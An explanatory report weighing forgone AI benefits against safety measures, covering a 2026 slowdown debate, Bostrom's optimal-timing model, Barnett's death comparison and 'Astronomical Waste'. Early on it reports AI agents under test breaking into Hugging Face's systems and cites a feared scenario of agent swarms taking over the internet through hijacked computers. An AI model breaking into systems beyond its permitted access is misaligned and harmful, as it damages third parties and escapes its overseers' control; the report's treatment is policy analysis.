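# Forgone AI benefits as a claimed cost of safety measures

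## What it means to count forgone AI benefits as a cost

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories called for slower progress in their field, and opponents answered that patients would die as a result of a slowdown. The opponents were counting forgone benefits as a cost. Anyone who delays a benefit to avoid a danger gives something up, and an honest account of the decision has to include that loss. It is much less clear how large the loss would be for AI, because many of the benefits at stake do not exist yet.

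The call followed an incident in July, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked companies to slow the rate at which their models gain capabilities. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace needed to slow, though they seemed to differ on what to do about it.

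Some opponents of a slowdown suspected the laboratories' motives, and others worried about China. A separate argument concerns patients. Mika Newton, who runs a company that assembles patients' medical histories, made it most fully in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* (2026), arguing that a slowdown means accepting harms that people can count today to avoid harms that may never come. *La paradoja de frenar la IA*, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, gives perhaps the best reason to take such losses seriously, which is that they are invisible. Damage from an AI system makes headlines, while a medicine found three years late because of a rule is never reported as a loss. That is true, but it also means that nobody can check how large these losses are.

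The AI race could also harm patients. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) cites the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a billing firm, which affected about 193 million people, and raises the question of what attackers could do with AI agents that work around the clock. So concern for patients does not by itself settle whether safety measures are justified.

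### Safeguards, counterfactuals and catastrophe

A safeguard is any measure people take to lower the risk from an AI system, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from answering certain questions, a round of tests before release, or a pause in training. A forgone benefit is something good that people miss out on, or get later, because of a safeguard.

The main difficulty is in the words "would have had", which refer to a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the safeguard. Other obstacles could still have delayed the benefit. Newton writes that every day in his own work he sees information that a doctor needs sitting in another hospital's record system, which cannot exchange data with the doctor's own. AI safeguards did not cause that delay, and removing them would not end it.

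Companies may also slow down without anyone telling them to. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 to tighten security and run more tests, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from the career advice group 80,000 Hours. A law requiring the same pause would have added no cost. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Chris Selland, who lectures in entrepreneurship, says he expects the pace to moderate anyway, because it doesn't pay to advance models faster than the market can absorb them. If he is right, a mandatory slowdown would cost less than a comparison with the pace of 2026 suggests. The 80,000 Hours transcript instead describes a race in which every week of restraint lets a rival release a better model and no company wants to slow down first. If so, a mandatory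 slowdown would change companies' behavior more, and both its cost and its effect on risk would be larger.

Catastrophic risk is the probability of an event that kills very many people or permanently ends human control of the future. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That alone would be a disaster but not a catastrophe in this sense. He also fears that the damage would keep growing as models become more capable, which could make it a catastrophe.

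### Three costs that critics run together

A safeguard can cost money, since a company that must assess risks and admit outside evaluators pays for staff, lawyers and time. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) makes the usual complaint that large firms absorb such costs more easily than new competitors can, and El Espectador warns that rules meant to control large firms may end up protecting them. These are fair points about who pays. The spending shows up in company accounts, so a government can estimate it beforehand and check it later. But it counts as lost cures only if someone shows that the firm it shut out, or the research it crowded out, would have produced them.

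A safeguard can also make a product less useful today. A filter against biological weapons may refuse a microbiologist's legitimate question, and a company may delay a finished model for months of testing. Users notice these losses immediately, and researchers can measure them fairly directly, for instance by counting the harmless requests a model refuses or comparing the same model with the filter on and off.

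Forgone benefits also include future goods that arrive late or never, such as a drug that a stronger model would have helped to find or the growth that would have come from faster research. The largest, such as curing most diseases or compressing decades of science into a few years, are called transformative benefits, and their size gives the argument about delay its force. Nobody can observe these future benefits, so every estimate of them is a forecast.

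Some people take seriously the possibility that a pause would mean the benefits of AI never arrive. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that investment drives AI progress in the short run and that its momentum would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long collapse of funding. After that, only the steady improvement of computer chips would drive progress. The argument depends on how investors would behave, which is hard to predict. Even if it is right, this mechanism alone would cause a long delay rather than a permanent loss, because chips would keep improving.

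People can incur one of these costs without the others. 80,000 Hours points out that if companies stopped building stronger models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would still work as they do now, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. Maya Mikhailov, who heads Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers do not use the newest models.

Newton starts from an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year, and calls this the baseline that a slowdown would protect. But this is the total harm from diagnostic error, and AI would remove at most part of it. He then cites two studies of tools that already work. In the first, five hospitals used software that monitored the vital signs and laboratory results of 590,736 patients for signs of sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection. Among the patients it flagged, mortality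 from sepsis was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This was not a randomised comparison, and quick confirmation may partly reflect better-staffed wards. The second study is stronger. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI group had 29% more cancers detected, with no more false alarms.

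Neither tool is a frontier model, the field's term for the most capable general systems, as Newton acknowledges. He writes that the medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised do not resemble the runaway intelligence in the headlines, and that anyone who means to slow only frontier models should say so plainly. Amodei did say so. His proposals address frontier companies, and he adds that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. This slowdown would therefore not affect the benefits Newton counts.

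Benefits could still be lost indirectly. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026) suggests that alarm about frontier models could scare patients, hospitals and investors away from useful medical tools, but it doesn't measure this effect. It cites a survey in which 76% of American physicians saw advantages in AI for patient care, up from 65% a few years earlier, but that figure dates from March and cannot show what happened after September. The column also mentions an OpenAI case study of general-purpose models used in antibiotic discovery. This example is more relevant because the future benefit does depend on the technology that Amodei wants to slow, although using a model in the search is still some way from producing a drug.

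### Where the loss enters a decision

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a safety measure if what it achieves is worth more than what people give up for it. Forgone benefits are among the things given up and are counted at their expected value, so a cure that comes late because of a safeguard counts against the safeguard in proportion to the chance that it would have come on time. British safety law gives more weight to the risk. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when the side of an underground road gave way, and the Court of Appeal had to decide which precautions were "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice that the precaution demands, "whether in money, time or trouble"; an employer may leave the precaution out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Forgone benefits would be an odd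 sort of sacrifice, since the coal board's was its own expense in propping up roads, whereas the people who go without a late cure are mostly strangers to the company that installs the safeguard. If they do count, the two tests can give opposite answers. A forgone benefit slightly larger than the risk removed is enough to defeat a safeguard in ordinary analysis but far too small to do so under gross disproportion. Regulators express how much larger it must be as a disproportion factor.

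### The five factors

A claim about future goods comes down to a product of five quantities:

Loss = V × p × d × s × u

- V is the yearly value of the benefit once it exists, in lives, years of life or money. It depends on whether people who do not exist yet count, on how economists trade longer lives against growth and danger, and on what regulators do with effects that nobody can quantify.
- p is the probability that AI delivers the benefit when its advocates say it will. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) raises the matter bluntly: two years after Amodei's best-known essay on the promise of AI, Americans are entitled to ask which diseases it has cured. Better evidence on p would come from the grounds of the executives' forecasts, the results of drugs found with AI in clinical trials, and the record of large projects and earlier technologies.
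- d is the number of years by which the safeguard postpones the benefit. A one-year pause need not delay a cure by one year, because trials and factories take their own time; if wolajacy is right about investors, it could also delay a cure by far more. Past delays of useful technologies bear on this factor.
- s is the share of the benefit that the safeguard holds up, and the question there is whether safeguards block the capabilities that produce the benefits.
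- u is the share that nobody else supplies. The more replaceable a developer is, the smaller u becomes, so it matters what rivals do when one company or country holds back.

The core of the formula, V × d, holds even when new treatments spread slowly. If a drug takes a decade to reach everyone who needs it, and its yearly benefit then settles at V, a safeguard that delays the start by d years shifts the whole curve of yearly benefits to the right. The area between the old and shifted curves is still V × d. Slow uptake changes when the loss occurs but not its size, at least as long as nobody discounts later years or finds a better drug in the meantime.

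The other three factors are fractions, and any one of them can reduce the loss to zero. Because all five factors are multiplied together, someone who overestimates each one by a factor of two will overestimate the loss by a factor of thirty-two.

All five have to describe the same benefit. Newton's argument breaks this rule. His p is high because the sepsis and screening tools exist, but s is close to zero for those tools. For a cure that only a much stronger model could find, s may well be high, but p is then a guess. A calculation that uses p for the existing tools and s for the cure will make almost any safeguard look deadly.

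The formula also has limits. It treats a benefit that arrives later than promised as if it never arrived, although a safeguard might delay that later arrival too. A careful claimant would enter the later date as a separate claim with its own p. The formula also measures only the loss, so the harm that the safeguard prevents has to be counted separately. Finally, s can in principle be negative. Townhall's column on cancer proposes that developers spend at least three quarters of their computing power on serving people instead of on models that improve themselves, and cites an estimate that they now spend less than 40% that way. Under such a plan, limiting work on self-improving models would speed up work that serves people, and some patients would get their cures sooner because of the safeguard.

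Estimating the factor u takes more than market shares, because u also depends on how a slowdown by American laboratories would affect Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common assumption that Chinese laboratories would carry on at the same speed, because their developers learn a good deal from American models and would have less to learn from. If so, rivals would replace less of the lost benefit than people expect. They would also add less danger, so an American safeguard would give up more benefit but also reduce risk more.

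### The positions

The first position is that each year of delay leads to deaths that AI's benefits would have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modeled this argument mathematically. The second position gives postponed benefits little weight, because a cure that comes some years late can still help people, whereas a catastrophe could eliminate all later benefits and the people who would have had them. The third position is to pace development while keeping the benefits. Amodei (2026) takes this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable but still wants AI to slow down enough to be safe.

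These positions depend on different parts of the calculation. The view that delay kills requires all five factors to be large. The second view can accept that they are and still hold that their product is small compared with the catastrophe. The case for pacing requires d to stay short and the time gained to lower the risk enough to outweigh the benefits lost to delay. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, concede that slowing down would come at the expense of new cures. For now, they would only prepare the means to slow down, through policies that have little downside if the danger proves overblown. From the other side, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters to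 the calculation because if a benefit arrives only when nothing goes badly wrong, its p already accounts for the catastrophic risk.

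## The argument that every year of delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from aging and disease. People who want AI to advance quickly start from this number because they expect that a sufficiently capable AI would save many of these people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed in 2023 that slowing AI costs lives, but this does not settle how much danger would be worth accepting to save them. Nick Bostrom has tried to answer that question with a mathematical model. Matthew Barnett, who has argued for faster development in a series of forum essays, has tried to answer it with a simpler comparison of deaths.

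Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that neither building superintelligence nor forgoing it is safe. He defines superintelligence loosely, as AI that could greatly speed up medicine and other science. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on developing it, hold that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone alive today will still die within some decades unless medicine changes radically. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery, which he thinks is a better analogy than the Russian roulette others have suggested. The operation might kill the patient. Without it, the risk of dying on any given day is small, but the patient will probably die within months. Accepting a dangerous operation can make sense, and so can waiting for a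 better surgeon, but only for a limited time.

Bostrom's argument is stronger than Andreessen's because it doesn't depend on AI being safe. He assumes AI is dangerous and asks how much of that danger a person who wants to go on living should accept. He considers the question only from the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or who will exist whatever we do. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

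### The cut-off for launching at all

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk forever would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

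(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The general version uses the mortality hazard, the probability of dying per year. If the hazard stays constant, expected remaining life is one divided by the hazard, so 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 1/40. Write m0 for the hazard before a launch, m1 for the hazard after a successful one, and q0 and q1 for the quality of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

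x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cut-off rises to 98.6%. If AI adds only 20 years, so that people live another 60 instead of 40, the cut-off falls to one third, or to two thirds if all 60 years are twice as good.

The 97% figure has attracted the most attention, and it is easy to misread. In his replies to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom says that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable, because the simple model ignores many things that matter. The calculation also compares building superintelligence with never building it, whereas most people who want a slowdown want to build it later and more safely. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building it eventually. For a decision about safeguards, how long it is worth waiting matters more than whether to build it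 at all.

### How long to wait

Suppose that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a proportion k each year. Waiting a little longer then has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is a safer launch: if the risk now is P, a year of waiting removes about k × P of it, and each unit of risk removed is worth the long life that a catastrophe would have destroyed, 1/m1 years. People also get to live that year in the ordinary way. The cost is that a share m0 of them die during the year and miss the launch, which would have given them (1 − P)/m1 years on average. The two sides balance when

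k × P/m1 + 1 = m0 × (1 − P)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and solving for P gives

P = (m0 − m1) / (k + m0)

Delay increases expected life while the risk is above this threshold and decreases it once the risk has fallen to the threshold. With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1400 and k = 0.1, the threshold is about 19%.

Bostrom reaches the same result in his Appendix A by another route. He writes expected life-years as a function of the launch date t, sets the derivative to zero, and solves for the best date:

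t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

Here p0 is the risk today and r is his symbol for k. The risk at time t is p0 × e^(−rt), and substituting t* for t gives the threshold above. The numbers differ slightly because his tables use yearly rates. A 10% fall per year corresponds to a continuous rate of about 0.105, which puts the threshold at 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% takes about eight months to fall that far, which matches the wait in his table. The same table has a wrong entry for a starting risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year. It lists 14.3 years, but a reader who rebuilt the model pointed out that it should be about 31.4, and the formula gives the same figure.

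The formula also shows that the 1,400-year life expectancy hardly affects the timing. Since m1 is tiny, the threshold is close to m0/(k + m0). Lives of a million years would move it only from 19% to 20%. Someone who dies while waiting loses the same future as someone who dies in a catastrophe, so once that future is long enough, its length cancels out. The timing then depends on how fast people are dying compared with how fast the risk is falling.

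In Bostrom's model, both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an early launch. If the risk halves every year, the model favors launching once it falls to about 3%, which takes 2.6 years from a starting risk of 20%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, and the model favors launching at once even when the risk is 50%, because waiting reduces it so little. The model favors long waits when progress is between these extremes or the starting risk is very high. It therefore doesn't support a pause for someone who thinks that AI is very dangerous and safety research is nearly useless, unless the danger is great enough to justify never building it.

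### What the refinements change

Bostrom then adds features of real preferences one at a time. Many people care less about what happens to them in the distant future, so he applies a yearly discount of 3%. This makes centuries of extra life worth much less today but barely reduces the weight of the risk of dying soon, so the best launch date moves later. With no safety progress, a 50% risk goes from being worth taking at once to never being worth taking.

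He next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. This again moves the launch earlier, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, the threshold can never exceed about 34%, however good the future is, because a better future is also more important not to lose.

Finally, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each additional year of life somewhat less than the one before, which lengthens the wait. The table shows his waiting times when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

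| Version of the model | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With caution about gambles | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These versions treat the rate of safety progress as constant. Bostrom thinks it more likely that progress will jump once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about the first four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. The first sixteen months remove almost half the risk. Progress is then too slow to justify the deaths during further waiting, unless the risk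 started very high. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

He also considers the case where people can shorten the years before such a system exists. In his model, when safety progress in those years is slow, it is often best to get through them quickly and then pause, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if the system would by default take ten years to arrive, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 5% a year until then, the best plan is to build it immediately and wait 1.3 years before using it widely. On this account, a slowdown today uses up time that would improve safety more if it came later.

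Bostrom also considers safety tests, supposing that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is and that tests give imperfect evidence as work on it proceeds. The best policy is then to launch if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Averaged over possible systems, testing lengthens the wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years in one scenario and cuts the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and leaves the risk slightly higher. People are better off with testing in both scenarios. This is a good argument for tests even for those who want to go fast, but it only works if companies are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

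### Bostrom's own caveats

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he cautions against fixating on the exact numbers. He also says that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but treats it as one component of a more plausible position. Critics have objected strongly to his leaving out future generations, and this objection is part of the case for giving postponed benefits little weight.

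He also warns that no one controls the date of superintelligence, and that a real pause could go wrong in ways a model of the ideal date leaves out. It might come too early and discredit later calls for a pause, move the work to less careful countries or into the military, or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up some of its lead on extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when rivals catch up. But he says any such lead is only a few months, while the best pause in his models is often a year or more. A pause of that length would usually require an agreement among rivals or a government mandate, and he trusts both of those less.

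His baseline also depends on what medicine could do without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-aging drugs would greatly lengthen the best wait, and says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years. One reader objected that he builds detailed scenarios for safety progress but never estimates how likely this medical progress is. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late. That possibility is also a reason to doubt that today's death rate is the right measure of how many lives would be lost in a long pause, since weaker AI would presumably keep helping medicine during the pause.

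### The death rate in the model

The waiting times depend heavily on m0, and 1/40 is too high for the purpose. A hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 560,000 a day. The actual figure is about 0.76%, since about 62 million of some 8.2 billion people die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to the same annual total.

The gap arises because he turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant yearly risk. The average is reasonable, but most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die next year and much more likely to die in their seventies or eighties. A constant risk moves many of those late deaths to the near future. This affects the timing a good deal, because the formula compares the safety gained next year with the deaths next year. It doesn't affect the 97% cut-off, which uses only the averages.

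This report's calculation uses Bostrom's formula with m0 = 0.0076 and everything else unchanged. The launch threshold falls from about 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by 10% a year, it is worth waiting eleven years to reduce it, compared with eight months in his table. If it starts at 50%, the wait grows from about nine years to twenty.

Eleven years is probably somewhat too long, because the person-affecting view counts only people alive today, and a larger share of them will die each year as they get older. If their death rate had risen to 1% by the time of the launch, the threshold would be about 8% and the wait nearly nine years. The correction is also smaller in the version with a 3% discount and life twice as good, where the threshold drops from about 25% to about 16% and the wait for a 20% risk goes from nothing to a little over two years. Much of the hurry in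 that version comes from impatience for a better life, which a lower death rate doesn't affect.

In his replies to readers, Bostrom does not address the death rate, but he does discuss how the best launch date differs between people. The same formula shows how large those differences are. An American man of 25 has had roughly a 4% chance of dying before 45, or about 0.2% a year. In the basic model, with safety progress of 10% a year, he should want to wait until the risk from launching is below 2%. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year should accept a risk of about 50%. One reader complained that the paper takes the standpoint of a person over sixty with cancer and no family. That is unfair to Bostrom, who says that the old and sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and thinks that giving priority to the worst off brings the best date forward. But applying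 an annual death rate of 1/40 to the whole population does give everyone the urgency of someone much older than the typical living person.

### Barnett's comparison

Barnett's argument is simpler. He supposes that AI has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity, and that a ten-year pause would cut this to 1%. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, or 680 million in all, which is 8.3% of everyone alive. If AI could have saved them, the pause exposes the average person to an 8.3% chance of death to remove a 1% chance. By the same reasoning, even a two-year pause that halved the risk would do more harm than good, since about 1.7% of people would die during it.

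The calculation assumes that AI would start preventing every death on the first day of the pause. That is clearly too generous, because treatments take years to develop, test and get to patients, but the two sides would still balance if AI prevented only about 12% of the deaths. The result depends more on how long the people saved would live. Barnett assumes that AI medicine would greatly extend human life, so a death from old age during the pause counts as much as any other. If AI gave each person it saved only ten more years, while extinction took 40 from the average person, it would have to prevent nearly half of the deaths during the pause for the two sides to balance.

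Barnett's conclusion depends mostly on his low starting risk. A ten-year pause has to remove about eight percentage points of risk to make up for the 8.3% of people who die during it, which is impossible if the risk starts at 2%. Bostrom's formula gives the same answer, even with the death rate corrected. If a pause halves the risk in ten years, the threshold is about 9%, so someone who counts only people alive today should not want to wait if they put the risk at 2%, but should want to wait for years if they put it at 20%. Barnett thinks acceleration is the sensible personal choice below a risk of about 15%, and he accepts that delay would be rational for someone who thought extinction likely. His 15% is close to the threshold in the version of Bostrom's formula that includes discounting and a better life, but well above the threshold in the basic version at today's death rate. People who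 want to speed up and people who want to pause therefore disagree mostly about how large the risk is and how fast it can fall, and neither can be worked out from the number of people who die each day.

Barnett gives another argument for counting only people alive today. Supporters of a pause often say that extinction would destroy an enormous future, which outweighs any harm from delay. He replies that if AI systems replaced humans, civilization would continue, and the AI systems might have lives as valuable as ours. On his view, the loss, considered impartially, would then be much smaller than if an asteroid had caused the extinction. The main remaining loss would be to the people who died, who also have the most to gain from faster AI development. He concedes that the reply fails if the AI systems are not conscious or if their civilization contains great suffering. Nobody knows whether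 either is true, so the reply weakens the appeal to the far future without removing it.

He also claims that blocking a cure is a harm. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that delayed medical progress is only a forgone benefit, since patients can sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have discovered the cure. The reply was that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head has certainly harmed the patient, and that a government that forces AI companies to stop harms patients in the same way.

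The comparison is fair as far as force is concerned, but the surgeon endangers nobody else. If the operation might kill everyone in the hospital, stopping it could be right even though the patient dies. The defender of the surgeon comparison admitted that his case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low. Calling the loss a harm therefore doesn't remove the need to compare it with the danger, but it does affect who has to justify themselves. On this view, a law that forces a pause harms patients, so the government has to show that the danger justifies that harm, while a company that voluntarily holds back a model has only declined to help them.

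## The argument that postponed benefits weigh little against catastrophe

Bostrom and Barnett both count only people alive today when they estimate what would be lost by delaying AI. In 2003, Bostrom made the best-known argument for the opposite conclusion, that almost any delay is worth accepting if it makes human extinction even slightly less likely. That earlier paper mainly considers everyone who might ever live, so it doesn't contradict his later one.

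### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom (2003) opens "Astronomical Waste" by noting that stars burn fuel that nobody uses. An advanced civilization could use this energy to support worthwhile lives, so lives that could have existed are lost every year until people settle space. To estimate how many, he assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10^13 stars. Computers built around each star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The stars could then support 10^38 simulated people at once. If a life lasts about a century, a century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second.

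Readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person can use his more cautious figure. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, every second of delay would still mean losing more than 10^13 lives.

Bostrom argues that safety should take priority over speed, even though the losses from delay seem to be an overwhelming reason to hurry. An existential catastrophe, which he defines as one that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential, could prevent civilization from ever reaching the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

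If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point saves ten million years on average. A ten-year pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in a hundred million. If only living people count, as in Barnett's calculation, the same pause has to lower the risk by about eight percentage points.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on several moral assumptions. Future lives have to be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption because most people think present lives are. A happy life must count for nearly as much when many other people are also happy. The date of a life must also matter little. Bostrom says the argument can accommodate some discounting of the future, but a steady yearly rate would undo it. If goods lost 1% of their value per year of delay, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify only a year or two of delay.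 But at that rate, a death a hundred years from now would count for little more than a third as much as a death today, which is hard to defend.

The most important assumption is the impersonal view, which treats it as a loss when possible people never come to exist. Bostrom said in 2003 that the conclusion changes without it. If only existing people count, and none of them will live to see space settled, extinction takes an average of about 40 years from each of them. He considered this a very important harm but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe, but also from dying of old age first. Speed then has to be balanced against safety, and Bostrom tries to calculate that balance in his 2026 paper. He originally planned to include the impersonal view too, but set it aside for future work that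 he says might never get done.

Both views have ugly implications. One commenter on LessWrong calls the impersonal view ghastly because it treats billions of living people as negligible. Another points out that, under the person-affecting view, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality.

Even the impersonal view doesn't favor waiting forever, because something else could end civilization during a pause. Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021) in which the best time to launch comes when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportion, no faster than the yearly risk from everything else. Write b for that yearly risk and k, as before, for the proportion by which safety research reduces the risk from AI each year. The launch threshold is then

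P = b / (k + b)

If k is 0.1 and b is one in a thousand, the threshold is about 1%, and a risk that starts at 20% takes roughly 30 years to fall that far. If b is one in a hundred, the threshold is about 9% and the wait is about eight years. So the length of the pause depends a good deal on how safe the world would be without advanced AI, and Bostrom thinks the other risks seem likely to increase.

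### Whether people can recover from a delay

One can reach a similar conclusion without imagining 10^38 lives. Suppose a ten-year pause delays a cure for cancer. Researchers find the cure after the pause and all later patients receive it, so civilization loses ten years of the cure. If AI wipes out humanity, nobody ever receives it, and no later decision can correct the mistake. People can end a pause, however, if they learn that the danger was small.

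The obvious reply is that patients who die during the pause don't recover either. For them, the delay is as final as an extinction.

The reply is right, but extinction would still be worse than a delay. At current death rates, more than nine in ten people alive today would survive a ten-year pause and could still benefit from the cure, whereas extinction would kill everyone. Assuming that AI would otherwise have prevented every death, extinction is about twelve times as bad as a ten-year pause even on the person-affecting view, though this is far less than the factor of millions that the impersonal view implies.

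The recovery argument applies only to irreversible catastrophes, so it doesn't cover the attack on the internet that Amodei fears, after which people would rebuild. It also assumes that the pause itself doesn't make an irreversible outcome more likely, but Bostrom describes one way it could. If chips and algorithms kept improving while developers trained no new models, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended, before people had a chance to adapt to weaker systems.

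### Averages, preferences and consent

One reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper asked what its simplest model would permit. Suppose someone could kill 97% of people with certainty and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The model treats this deal as equivalent to a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. The reader considers the gamble even worse, because the survivors of the certain deal could have descendants. So anyone who finds the certain deal horrible and cares even slightly about future generations should reject the gamble too.

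Bostrom answered that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technology to continue, even if the results are the same on average. The certain deal would also leave some people with enormously long lives and others with none, while in the gamble everyone would live or die together. These are good reasons not to treat the two deals as equivalent, but they don't answer the point about future generations, which his paper leaves out.

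The reader also noted that the risk at launch is still high in the version that allows waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching is optimal in the model once the risk reaches 32%. That figure relies on Bostrom's overly high death rate, and with the actual rate the threshold is about 12%. But a 12% risk to everyone still means about a billion expected deaths.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that by counting only living people, Bostrom can reach a reckless conclusion and then disown it by saying he only calculated what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for which questions they choose to publish first. Others made similar complaints on LessWrong, where Bostrom replied that working out one moral position at a time is normal in philosophy. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit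 their present citizens than as if they care equally about all possible people. A critic replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that practically any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily. Both can be right, since people can care about the future of humanity without caring about every possible future person as much as about themselves.

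Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, though this is only a guess. A defender of the person-affecting view cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked plainly, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad, but that is a different question from what risk they would accept for themselves. The 95% case is also extreme, because under Bostrom's model it is better to launch at such a risk only if waiting would make AI hardly any safer.

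Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. A patient who undergoes a dangerous operation agrees to it, but in Bostrom's comparison the patient is all of humanity. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. When a LessWrong reader raised a related complaint, Bostrom replied that his analysis can inform whoever ought to decide, and that the decision will probably come from far from ideal processes. That may be a fair prediction, but it isn't a reason to accept a risk that a few companies impose. Consent is also a problem for a pause, since the sick people who would die during one haven't agreed to it either. A fair vote would have to offer both options, and either result would bind a large minority.

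Some people who could benefit from faster progress still prefer to wait. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She had her ovaries removed at 35, and carriers have a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by 40. Yet in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that she hopes the next models will disappoint.

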